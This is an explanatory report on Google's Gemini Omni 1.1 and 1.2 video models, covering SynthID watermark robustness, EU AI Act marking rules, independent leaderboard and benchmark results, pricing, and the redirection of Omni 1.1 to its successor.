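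Google has also been inconsistent about where people can check for SynthID. In November 2025 the Gemini app could check images, and Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* promised that video, audio and Google Search would follow. In May 2026, Google wrote that people could check Omni videos in the Gemini app, in Gemini in Chrome and in Search. Six months later, a Google DeepMind page still described Chrome and Search as "coming soon", though the page may be out of date. The Gemini app is the only place that all the statements about Omni agree on.

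### How well the marks survive ordinary processing

Viewers rarely see the exact file a model produced, because editors adjust a video's colours and websites compress it to save space. Google gives no figures in its launch posts or developer documentation for how often the SynthID watermark in Omni's videos survives these changes. The nearest evidence comes from images and from other watermarks.

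*SynthID-Image* tested several image watermarks against changes such as noise, colour shifts and overlays. The researchers set each detector to wrongly flag only 0.1% of unmarked images. In the hardest setting, the SynthID version found more than 99% of marked images overall, and more than 98% after several changes in combination. It beat the other methods by 16 percentage points in that setting and by 9 points when the changes were random. One competitor, StegaStamp, often did best on individual kinds of change but harmed the pictures most, since a stronger signal is easier both to detect and to see.

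These are very good results, although they come from SynthID's developers and cover only still images. Even a small error rate matters when a website checks many clips. Suppose the same rates held for video, and a website checked a million clips, of which 10,000 came from Omni. The detector would find about 9,900 of those and wrongly flag about 990 others, so one in eleven flagged clips would be a false alarm. If only 1,000 clips came from Omni, about half of the flagged clips would be false alarms. The website could require a higher score before flagging a clip, but it would then miss more watermarked clips.

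*Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) tested a different watermark for video, which hides a digital signature in the footage. The test used only three clips. The signature could still be verified on all three after normal compression, added noise, changes in brightness, halving the resolution and restoring it, or converting the frame rate from 30 to 24 frames per second. After heavier compression, it could be verified on only one.

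The drop is sudden because the system uses an error-correcting code, which adds extra data so that a computer can repair a limited number of wrong bits. The signature is recovered perfectly if the errors stay within that limit, but verification fails if they exceed it, even when most of the bits are right.

Cropping and rotation reduced the accuracy of the bits to roughly the level of guessing. The researchers also tried a variant that handled cropping better. It worked on all three clips when 90% of the picture remained and on two when 80% remained, but it failed when the frame rate changed. Designers have to decide which ordinary edits matter most, and Google has not published how it decided for Omni.

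Software can also look for signs of AI generation in videos that carry no mark. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested such detectors on videos from 15 generator set-ups. It scored them by how often they would rank a random AI video as more suspicious than a random real one, so 50% is guessing. On one set of videos, the best detectors, which look for flaws in faces, lost 25 to 40 percentage points under very heavy compression. Three methods designed for AI-generated video lost nothing, but only because they were already close to guessing. These tests used stronger compression than the watermark test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They still show why it is useful to add a mark at the source, since a video that has passed through several websites may have few other signs left to detect.

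### The EU's rules on marking

Shortly before Google released Omni 1.1, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began requiring providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to the European Commission's summary, which gives no minimum detection rate, the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible".

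The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with two compliance deadlines set by an amending regulation. According to the law firm Cobalt, that regulation came into force on 27 July. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), explained that providers had to comply immediately for systems placed on the market on or after 2 August, but had until 2 December for older systems.

Omni 1.1 came out on 27 August. Google had to mark its videos from the first day if it counts as a new system, but had until December if it counts as an update to May's Omni Flash. The distinction made little practical difference because Google had been marking Omni's videos with SynthID since the May launch, and it no longer matters because the December deadline has passed.

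Google has also signed the part of a voluntary code of practice that deals with marking, as has Pletor, one of the services that offer Omni. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply with the law, while other companies have to convince the national authorities that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two parts by 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July.

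The second part of the code covers deployers, the law's term for organisations that use AI systems. They have to disclose deepfakes, which the law defines as content that resembles real people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. A travel company that uses Omni to make a realistic video of an existing beach may therefore need to label it. SynthID alone wouldn't be enough, because viewers can't see it. The Commission has published icons that companies can use to label deepfakes.

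## How the model compares in independent tests

Independent evidence about the Omni models comes mostly from websites where people vote for the better of two videos, and from a few academic tests. Nearly all of it concerns single short clips.

### The first leaderboard scores

Arena (2026) is a website that ranks AI models by blind vote. Voters compare two videos without knowing which model made which, and pick the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. On the standard version of this scale, the gap between two scores gives the share of votes the higher-scoring model should win:

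share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

On 10 June, the first Omni Flash led Arena's text-to-video board with 1,527 points, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 with 1,466, according to the website Agentpedia. With a 61-point lead, Omni Flash should have won about 59% of the votes between the two (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−61 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.587).

Omni Flash's score came from 2,649 votes, compared with 34,319 for Seedance 2.0, and Arena marked the score as preliminary. The margins of error were 14 points for Omni Flash and 8 for Seedance. If the two errors are independent, the real lead was probably between 45 and 77 points, which corresponds to winning 56% to 61% of votes. Arena had the model 20 days before Google released it to developers, who may have received a slightly different version.

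*Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* gives the same score of 1,527. It adds that Omni Flash came second to Seedance 2.0 on Arena's board for video editing, the feature Google promoted most. Omni Flash scored 1,347 points and Seedance 2.0 scored 1,377, which means Omni Flash should have won about 46% of the votes between them.

Google's raters put Omni Flash first on 504 editing examples and on the 1,003 text prompts of MovieGenBench, a public test set from Meta. In a test of animating 355 still images, it tied for first with Kling and Grok Imagine Video, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Google ran these comparisons itself, so the Arena result is the better guide.

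The *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks models on videos made from a still image. In August, before Omni 1.1 came out, the first Omni Flash was third with 1,182 points, behind Seedance 2.0 (1,191) and MiniMax H3 (1,184), a Chinese model that anyone can download. On the company's leaderboard for silent videos, Omni Flash was first with 1,365, ahead of MiniMax H3 (1,346) and Seedance 2.0 (1,337). Going by these scores, Omni Flash should have won about 54% of votes against Seedance 2.0 for silent videos, but just under 49% for videos with sound.

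The sound may have lost Omni Flash some votes, but the effect can't have been large in every test. In August, Omni Flash led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for text-to-video with sound, scoring 1,245 points to MiniMax H3's 1,242 and Seedance 2.0's 1,225, according to invideo (2026), which sells video tools.

### Where Omni 1.1 stands

Around the end of October, Omni 1.1 was fourth on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a newer version of the board for animated images with sound. It had 1,132 points, with a margin of error of 17. The top seven models were effectively tied, separated by only 19 points, and Artificial Analysis put Omni 1.1's likely rank anywhere from first to seventh.

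Artificial Analysis listed Seedance 2.5 at $34.12 per minute of video, Omni 1.1 at $9.12, MiniMax H3 at $4.80, and FLUX 3 Max, a model by the German company Black Forest Labs, at $2.55. A developer going by this leaderboard alone would have had little reason to choose Omni 1.1 over the two cheaper models.

An overall score can also hide large differences in performance between kinds of video. In its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis notes that one model may lead on human performance and lip sync while another leads on animation or on-screen text.

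Omni 1.1 did better on Arena. The scores below are from 1 December and leave out Omni 1.2, which led both boards. The last column gives Arena's median cost of one video made from text.

| Model | From text | From an image | Cost per video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omni 1.1 | 1,514 | 1,488 | $1.00 |
| First Omni Flash | 1,511 | 1,466 | $1.00 |
| Kling 4.0 | 1,505 | 1,498 | $1.54 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,487 | 1,495 | $2.31 |
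| Seedance 2.0 | 1,480 | 1,479 | $1.66 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,476 | 1,483 | $2.00 |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,456 | 1,495 | $0.80 |

Omni 1.1 ranked second of 51 models for videos made from text. It should win about 51% of votes against Kling 4.0, 54% against Seedance 2.5 and 70% against Veo 3.1, which had 1,364 points. For videos made from an image, Arena (2026) placed it fifth, behind Kling 4.0, MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.5 and its own successor. The gaps there are also small, so Kling, with a ten-point lead, should win only about 51% of votes against Omni 1.1.

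The first Omni Flash's lead over Seedance 2.0 had fallen from 61 points in June to 31 by December. That is below the range of 45 to 77 points implied by June's margins of error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Voters may have become less impressed as they got used to the model, or they may have started writing different prompts.

Judging by the costs Arena lists, its voters were probably comparing clips of different lengths. A dollar buys almost exactly ten seconds of Omni 1.1 at 720p, and the $3.20 listed for Veo 3.1 buys eight seconds, the longest clip Veo makes. Some voters may have preferred the Omni clips simply because they were longer.

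### Whether Omni 1.1 improved on the first Omni Flash

Omni 1.1 leads the first Omni Flash by only three points on Arena's text-to-video board, which corresponds to winning 50.4% of votes between the two. The small lead is unsurprising because most of what Google added in August was control over the video, which voters can't see in a finished clip. For videos made from an image, the lead is 22 points, or about 53% of votes.

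Artificial Analysis's scores suggest a slight improvement from Omni Flash to Omni 1.1. Omni Flash was nine points behind Seedance 2.0 in August, and Omni 1.1 was 11 points ahead of it in October. However, the October margins of error are large enough to account for the difference, and the voters may also have differed, because the newer leaderboard counts only evaluators whom Artificial Analysis has vetted. Comparing the two models' own scores, 1,182 in August and 1,132 in October, is less fair because the company fixes one model's score at 1,000 and measures the others against it, and it changed the fixed model from Seedance 1.5 Pro to Kling 3.0 in between.

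In *Omni flash 1.1*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complained that floral motifs and architectural decoration now looked distorted. The user posted a 720p video from each model, both made from the same prompt, which asked for a white marble ruin with a pointed arch, star-shaped lattice windows and painted flowers.

The complaint and the leaderboards could both be right, since few prompts on a public voting site involve this much fine ornament. But to rule out chance, the user would need perhaps 20 clips from each model and someone to judge them without knowing which model made each one.

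*Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash*, by the reseller Segmind, also compares the two models. Its tester gave both the same prompt and seed, and tried every resolution from 360p to 4K. The shared seed makes the comparison look more controlled than it is, because different models can turn the same starting noise into quite different videos. Segmind also says that Omni 1.1 "quietly drops" the earlier model's video references, but Google says they became usable only with Omni 1.1. Segmind is probably describing the options in its own service.

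### OmniVBench

*OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 video models use reference images and clips. The paper, published in September, identifies the Google model only as "Gemini Omni". This could be Omni 1.1, released in late August, or the first Omni Flash.

The benchmark has 813 cases in seven families, divided into 18 kinds of task. In each case, the model needs information that is in the reference but not in the written instruction. For example, a model might receive a clip of a dance and have to make a different character perform it, without any description of the steps. If the instruction described the dance, a model could ignore the clip and still do fairly well.

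The researchers scored each video in three ways. Reference fidelity is how closely the video reproduces what it should take from the reference. Instruction realization is whether the model did what the prompt asked, including taking only the right things from each reference. For example, a model asked to copy only a dance loses points if it also copies the original dancer's face. Both scores come from checklists written for each case, with 12,172 items in total, or about 15 per case. For the third score, separate software rates the video's technical quality, appearance and physical plausibility. The score for each family is the average of the three, on a scale of 0 to 100.

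| Family | What the reference supplies | Cases | Gemini Omni | Place | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | A character, object or scene | 112 | 75.02 | 6th | Seedance 2.0, 79.00 |
| Motion | An action or camera movement | 95 | 62.25 | 6th | Happy Horse 1.0, 68.58 |
| Style | A visual style | 43 | 69.24 | 1st | Seedance 2.5, 67.13 |
| Structure | Line art, untextured grey footage or rough sketches | 108 | 70.13 | 4th | Seedance 2.5, 73.35 |
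| Narrative | A storyboard, a story or the preceding shot | 120 | 75.11 | 1st | Seedance 2.5, 73.97 |
| Multi-content | Several characters, objects or scenes | 112 | 73.36 | 6th | Seedance 2.5, 77.77 |
| Cross-aspect | A mixture, such as a character and a dance | 223 | 70.18 | 4th | MiniMax H3, 72.36 |
| Overall | | 813 | 70.76 | 5th | Seedance 2.5, 72.68 |

MiniMax H3 was second overall with 72.41, followed by Seedance 2.0 with 70.91 and Alibaba's Happy Horse 1.0 with 70.89. Gemini Omni was fifth, 0.15 points behind Seedance 2.0. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the order from third to fifth means little. Kling 3.0 Omni was sixth with 68.59, and the other five models all scored below 60.

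The overall score weights every family equally, although style has only 43 cases and cross-aspect has 223. This helps Gemini Omni slightly, since style is one of its two best families. Weighting each family by its number of cases would keep the top five in the same order but put Gemini Omni about 0.8 points behind Seedance 2.0.

Gemini Omni followed instructions best of all 11 models in the motion family, scoring 94.8 for taking the right things from the reference and 96.1 for meeting the prompt's other requirements. Its low total must therefore come from the fidelity of the movement or the quality of the video. If its instruction score was about 95, the other two scores averaged roughly 46, compared with about 60 for Happy Horse. Gemini Omni seems to have followed the instruction to copy the dance and leave out the dancer, but to have got the steps wrong more often or made a worse-looking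 video.

This is similar to the result of Tang and colleagues' keyframe test, in which the first Omni Flash often changed the images it was supposed to reproduce. Gemini Omni's sixth place for content, where the task is to preserve a particular character, object or scene, is consistent with these results.

The missing version number matters most for the motion score, because the June preview didn't process video references correctly. If Li and colleagues tested that version through the Gemini API, the fault could explain much of the low score, and Omni 1.1 might do much better. But Gemini Omni came first in the narrative family, which also includes at least 75 cases that use a video as the reference. A general fault with video references should have lowered that score too, though by less if following a story requires less exact information from a clip than copying a dance does.

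### A Gemini model as the judge

Gemini 3.1 Pro selected which criteria applied to each case. After people had reviewed the checklists, it used them to score fidelity and instruction-following. As in Tang and colleagues' test, it may have favoured videos from other Gemini models.

Li and colleagues compared the automatic scores with those of three people on 100 cases. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.81 for fidelity, 0.78 for instructions and 0.86 for video quality. Correlations based only on the order of the scores were somewhat lower, at 0.77, 0.74 and 0.82. When the judge gave a single overall impression instead of using the checklists, agreement on order fell to 0.67 for fidelity and 0.69 for instructions.

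This is good agreement, but the judge could still be biased towards Gemini Omni. If it added three points to each of Gemini Omni's fidelity and instruction scores, the correlation across all the models would hardly change, because the gaps between strong and weak models are much larger than three points. But Gemini Omni's overall score would be two points too high, which is more than the gap between it and first place.

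If such a bonus existed, removing it would leave Gemini Omni near the top with 68.76, still just ahead of Kling's 68.59. But it might lose first place for style and narrative, which it won by only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The researchers could check for a bonus by having another company's model score the same videos.

The judge also assessed only part of each video. For motion, it compared ten pairs of frames, spread evenly over the reference and the result. A ten-second Omni clip has 240 frames, so the judge would miss a brief stumble between two of the ten it checked. It didn't score the sound.

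### Learning from examples

The only academic ranking that definitely used Omni 1.1 comes from Google. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026), by six Google DeepMind researchers, compared it with Seedance 2.5 in November. The researchers studied whether a video model can learn a task from a few worked examples in the request, as chatbots can, without further training.

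Their main test was a strange recolouring that they invented so that it couldn't have been in the models' training data. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The new red is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red plus 128, wrapping around to 0 after 255. A leaf-green pixel of (40, 160, 60) becomes (195, 160, 168), a greyish pink.

The prompt always described the recolouring rule in words, but without an example, Omni 1.1 did about as badly as if it had returned the picture unchanged. The researchers tried 32 ways of arranging the examples and the picture to be recoloured, such as in separate files or side by side in a grid. A single example reduced the error in 31 of these arrangements, and four examples reduced it further in 28. With moving video, four examples did better than one in only 20 of the 32 arrangements. Omni 1.1 sometimes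 mixed up parts of different examples, especially when they were packed closely together.

An example of the result alone helped nearly as much as a before-and-after pair. This suggests that developers may get better results from a sample frame with the right colours than from a paragraph describing those colours.

The researchers then gave both models eight more familiar tasks. Omni 1.1 made smaller errors than Seedance 2.5 on six of them, including judging the distance of objects, finding a way through a maze and predicting where a ball would roll. Seedance was better at picking out an object in a video after one example, and the two models were about equal at tracking people's joints after five examples.

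These results probably favor Omni 1.1 somewhat. Hochlehnert and colleagues chose how to present each task based on trials with Omni 1.1, and Seedance may do best with a different presentation. Seedance also had to track people with blurred faces, because ByteDance's service refused the original clips. The researchers say neither model yet rivals software built specifically for such tasks.

The ball task is relevant to Google's claim of "world understanding". Each model had to show a ball rolling over angled obstacles into one of three containers, so a video could look natural and still be wrong. Both models did better with examples, and errors were lowest with two or three. The examples may have provided information about how the ball moves, or only made the task clearer. On a wider set of 50 visual reasoning tasks, five examples reduced errors so little that the difference could be due to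 chance.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured the effect of making several videos and keeping the best. On the recolouring task, extra attempts reduced the error more when the request contained more examples. A developer who makes eight drafts might therefore get better results by including an example in the request. The measured gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best video by comparing each one with the correct answer, which a developer would not have.

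### What nobody has measured

None of these tests measured how well Omni 1.1 keeps a scene consistent when a video is extended three times to 40 seconds. OmniVBench comes closest, with 25 cases in which the model receives one shot and has to make the next with the same characters and places. But this tests consistency across only two shots, and Li and colleagues include the results in the narrative score. Hochlehnert and colleagues used Omni 1.1's extension mode, but to test whether the added footage followed the recolouring rule.

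The only figures for keyframes come from Tang and colleagues and are for the first Omni Flash. OmniVBench includes rough storyboards, but its judge treated the panels as a guide to events and composition, so a video could score well without matching any panel exactly.

The tests also barely cover upscaling. Arena lists a cost of one dollar per video, which suggests it tested 720p output. Artificial Analysis lists the 1080p price for Omni 1.1, but that doesn't establish which resolution its voters watched. Segmind made videos at 1080p and 4K, but it used only one prompt, which isn't enough to show how often the upscaler gets details wrong.

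Cost wasn't much of an obstacle. A hundred three-second clips at 360p, each with a fixed first and last frame, would have cost about $10, and a short program could compare each final frame with the image supplied. Fifty 40-second scenes at 720p would have cost a little over $200. But anyone who runs these tests now will probably be testing Omni 1.2, because of the redirection planned for 3 December.

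## Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the November successor

Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Omni 1.2) on 5 November 2026, ten weeks after Omni 1.1. In its announcement, Google promoted clips of up to 15 seconds made in a single pass, stronger consistency and a 30% lower price.

The table below compares the two models. The details of Omni 1.2 come mainly from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's notes for developers, and from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

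| | Omni 1.1 | Omni 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single clip | 3–10 s | 3–15 s |
| Longest upload for editing | 10 s | 15 s |
| Longest shot between two keyframes | 10 s | 10 s |
| One extension | 3–10 s | 3–10 s |
| Total length with extensions | 40 s | 30 s, according to the Gemini API notes |
| Resolutions | 360p, 720p, 1080p, 4K | The same |
| Reference images | Up to 10 (Agent Platform) | Up to 6 (Gemini API) |
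| Upscaling a finished video | Not documented | Yes (Agent Platform) |
| Video output, per million tokens | $17.50 | $12.00 |
| Ten seconds at 720p | $1.01 | $0.70 |
| Status on the Agent Platform | Preview | Generally available |

### What a 15-second pass changes

With Omni 1.1, a 15-second shot needed a 10-second clip and a 5-second extension. Omni 1.2 can generate the whole shot in one pass, so there is no join where the light or sound might change.

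A single pass can also help with timing. Suppose a waiter has to cross a restaurant and put down a cup in the 14th second. Omni 1.1 would finish the first ten seconds before starting on the rest, and by then the waiter might be too far from the table. A system like Wan's generates all the frames together, so it can adjust his pace from the start.

Dialogue benefits too. At 150 words a minute, a character can say about 25 words in ten seconds and 37 in fifteen.

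The drawback of a longer clip is that a mistake near the end spoils the whole thing. If every second of video has an independent 3% chance of a visible flaw, a 15-second clip comes out clean 63% of the time. At Omni 1.2's 720p price, getting one clean clip then costs $1.65 on average. Making ten seconds first and then adding five, repeating each step until it is clean, costs about $1.35, plus about ten cents for the earlier footage as input. This second estimate optimistically assumes that the join never causes a flaw.

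The extra length doesn't apply to every kind of request. A shot with a fixed first and last frame still can't exceed ten seconds.

### How many passes a longer scene needs

Because each extension still adds at most ten seconds, the longer first clip often saves nothing. For a scene of *L* seconds, Omni 1.1 needs *L* ÷ 10 passes, rounded up. For anything over 15 seconds, Omni 1.2 needs

1 + (*L* − 15) ÷ 10

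also rounded up.

| Finished scene | Omni 1.1 | Omni 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 s | 2 passes (10 + 5) | 1 pass |
| 25 s | 3 passes (10 + 10 + 5) | 2 passes (15 + 10) |
| 30 s | 3 passes (10 + 10 + 10) | 3 passes (15 + 5 + 10) |
| 40 s | 4 passes (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) | 4 passes (15 + 5 + 10 + 10), if Google allows this length |

Scenes of 30 and 40 seconds therefore take as many passes as before. If a scene has cuts, a developer can generate the shots separately. For example, a 30-second advert can be made from two 15-second shots, whereas it took three clips with Omni 1.1.

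The order of the extensions may matter. If Omni 1.2 still uses the last ten seconds as context, as Omni 1.1 did, the final pass of a 15 + 10 + 5 second scene can't use any of the original clip. In a 15 + 5 + 10 second scene, the final pass can use the original clip's last five seconds, which may be enough to show a character's face.

It is unclear whether Omni 1.2 can extend videos to 40 seconds, the limit Google announced for Omni 1.1. Google's Gemini API notes describe extension as "up to 30 seconds total length". The limit may have fallen, or the notes may confuse the longest video a user can extend with the longest result. Runware apparently made that mistake when it gave a 30-second total for Omni 1.1. Google Cloud's notes give no total.

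Developers should plan on a maximum of 30 seconds until someone tests whether a scene can run longer. Making a 30-second scene at 360p and trying to extend it by ten seconds would cost about a dollar.

If the lower limit is real, developers could probably get around it by uploading and extending only the last ten seconds, except in regions where Google bars users from extending uploads.

### The new price

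Google still counts a second of 720p video as 5,792 tokens, according to TrustList, which took its figures from Google's pricing page. The price of one second is now

5,792 × $12.00 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0695

compared with $0.101 for Omni 1.1. The exact reduction is 31%, which Google rounds to 30%, and it applies equally at every resolution.

| Setting | Omni 1.1, 10 s | Omni 1.2, 10 s | Omni 1.2, 15 s |
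| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360p | $0.34 | $0.23 | $0.35 |
| 720p | $1.01 | $0.70 | $1.04 |
| 1080p | $1.52 | $1.04 | $1.56 |
| 4K | $3.04 | $2.09 | $3.13 |

At 720p, a 15-second clip from Omni 1.2 costs about three cents more than a ten-second clip from Omni 1.1. The output cost of a 30-second scene falls from $3.04 to $2.09.

The cut is notable because longer clips should need more computation per second of video. In a system like Wan's, a clip 1.5 times as long needs 2.25 times as much self-attention computation, or 1.5 times as much per second. But Google charges the same rate per second for both lengths. It may have made the model more efficient, or it may be accepting a smaller margin to attract developers.

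Omni 1.2 is also cheaper than Veo 3.1 Fast at 720p, 1080p and 4K, unless Google has cut Veo's prices as well.

The prices for input and text output haven't changed, and the Gemini API still has no free tier for the model. Google doubled the rate limits for paying developers.

TrustList lists a maximum output of 65,536 tokens, which seems too low for the new clip length. Fifteen seconds of 720p video is billed as 86,880 tokens, and at that rate the limit would cover only 11.3 seconds. Omni 1.1's limit of 57,920 tokens was exactly enough for ten seconds. Google may have stopped applying the limit to video, or it may count tokens differently for billing.

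### Upscaling, seeds and references

One of the main problems with cheap drafts is that the final version may not match. Omni 1.2 solves this by upscaling the draft itself. On the Agent Platform, a developer can send back a finished 360p video with the task set to "upscale" and receive it at 720p or 1080p. A 720p video can be upscaled to 1080p or 4K.

Upscaling is also slightly cheaper. Generating a 360p draft and upscaling it to 720p uses 4,827 tokens per second of video, about 17% fewer than generating the video at 720p. At Omni 1.2's token price, eight ten-second drafts and one upscaled version cost about $2.20, compared with $3.72 for eight drafts and a new 720p video with Omni 1.1. Because upscaling adds detail that wasn't in the draft, a developer who needs an accurate face or readable text may still prefer to generate the video again.

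The Gemini API notes don't mention upscaling.

Google Cloud now lets developers choose the seed for the random starting noise. The same request with the same seed should return the same video, which is useful for comparing prompts. If a developer changes "morning light" to "evening light" and keeps the seed, a difference in camera movement is more likely to come from the prompt than from different noise.

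Reference limits vary by service. In its Gemini API notes, Google claims better consistency "across up to 6 reference images", while Pletor accepts ten images and three videos. Google may consider results reliable with up to six images but allow more in a request.

Developers editing or extending a video on the Agent Platform can add at most two reference images. If a scene has three characters who have all dropped out of the context, the developer has to leave one out or try putting two in the same image.

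Audio references still seem to be missing, since Google Cloud lists only text, images and video as inputs.

### Who got access

Google opened Omni 1.2 to more people in some products and fewer in others. The list below follows Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, an article for the website Android Authority:

- In the Gemini app, only subscribers to AI Ultra can make 15-second videos. Google had offered Omni 1.1's scene extension there to Plus and Pro subscribers as well.
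- In Google Flow, free users get access too. Google mentioned directing scenes and editing over several turns, but did not say whether free users get every feature.
- In Google Vids, an online video editor, users can make 15-second clips at no extra cost.
- Developers can use the model through the Gemini API, and businesses through Google Cloud.

Oberoi considers it plausible that Plus and Pro subscribers will get the model in the Gemini app later, but Google has given no date.

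The biggest improvement for businesses is reliability. Unlike Omni 1.1, Omni 1.2 is generally available on the Agent Platform, and companies can reserve capacity through provisioned throughput.

### Google's claims and the first scores

Google says Omni 1.2 keeps characters, objects and scenes more consistent, with "less visual drift or morphing across motion and camera transitions". It says the same of shots between two keyframes and of extended clips. Google also says the model follows references more closely, produces more natural speech with accurate lip movements, and gives better control of camera moves such as drone flights and zoom-outs.

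These claims address weaknesses that testers had found in earlier versions, but Google's release notes contain no measurements of the improvement.

Omni 1.1 and the June preview could already edit videos turn by turn, though Oberoi also presents this as a step beyond Omni 1.1. The clearest change in editing is that the new model can handle longer videos. A developer who wants to change the colour of a coat throughout a 29-second advert now has to split the advert into two pieces, rather than the three that earlier models needed.

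TrustList found no independent test of Omni 1.2 when it listed the model. By 1 December, Omni 1.2 ranked first on Arena's text-to-video and image-to-video leaderboards. The models behind it scored 1,514 and 1,498 points respectively, so Omni 1.2 scored at least that much on each.

This is good evidence that people like Omni 1.2's videos, but it doesn't test Google's specific claims. A voter who prefers one clip of a dancer to another doesn't check whether the dancer matches a reference photo or would still look the same after two extensions. If Arena showed 15-second clips from Omni 1.2 alongside 10-second clips from other models, the extra length may also have won it some votes.

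### What happened to Omni 1.1

Google gave developers four weeks' notice that it would replace Omni 1.1. From 3 December, requests for gemini-omni-1.1-flash in the Gemini API go to Omni 1.2 at the new, lower price, which in effect retired Omni 1.1 there. Google's notes up to that date record no postponement.

Google has handled several other models this way. In October, it began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to its release notes. But in June, it shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash models and told developers to switch.

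Redirection keeps programs running but can change their output. Videos made with prompts tuned to Omni 1.1 may look different. If Omni 1.2 does have lower limits, a program that extends scenes to 40 seconds could fail at the last step, and one that sends ten reference images might have to send fewer. Developers should test both cases even if they haven't changed their code.

The notice covers only the Gemini API. Google Cloud still listed a price for Omni 1.1 at the end of November, so the preview may remain available on the Agent Platform for some time. Resellers may keep the old name on their websites, but those that use the Gemini API will now be supplying Omni 1.2.
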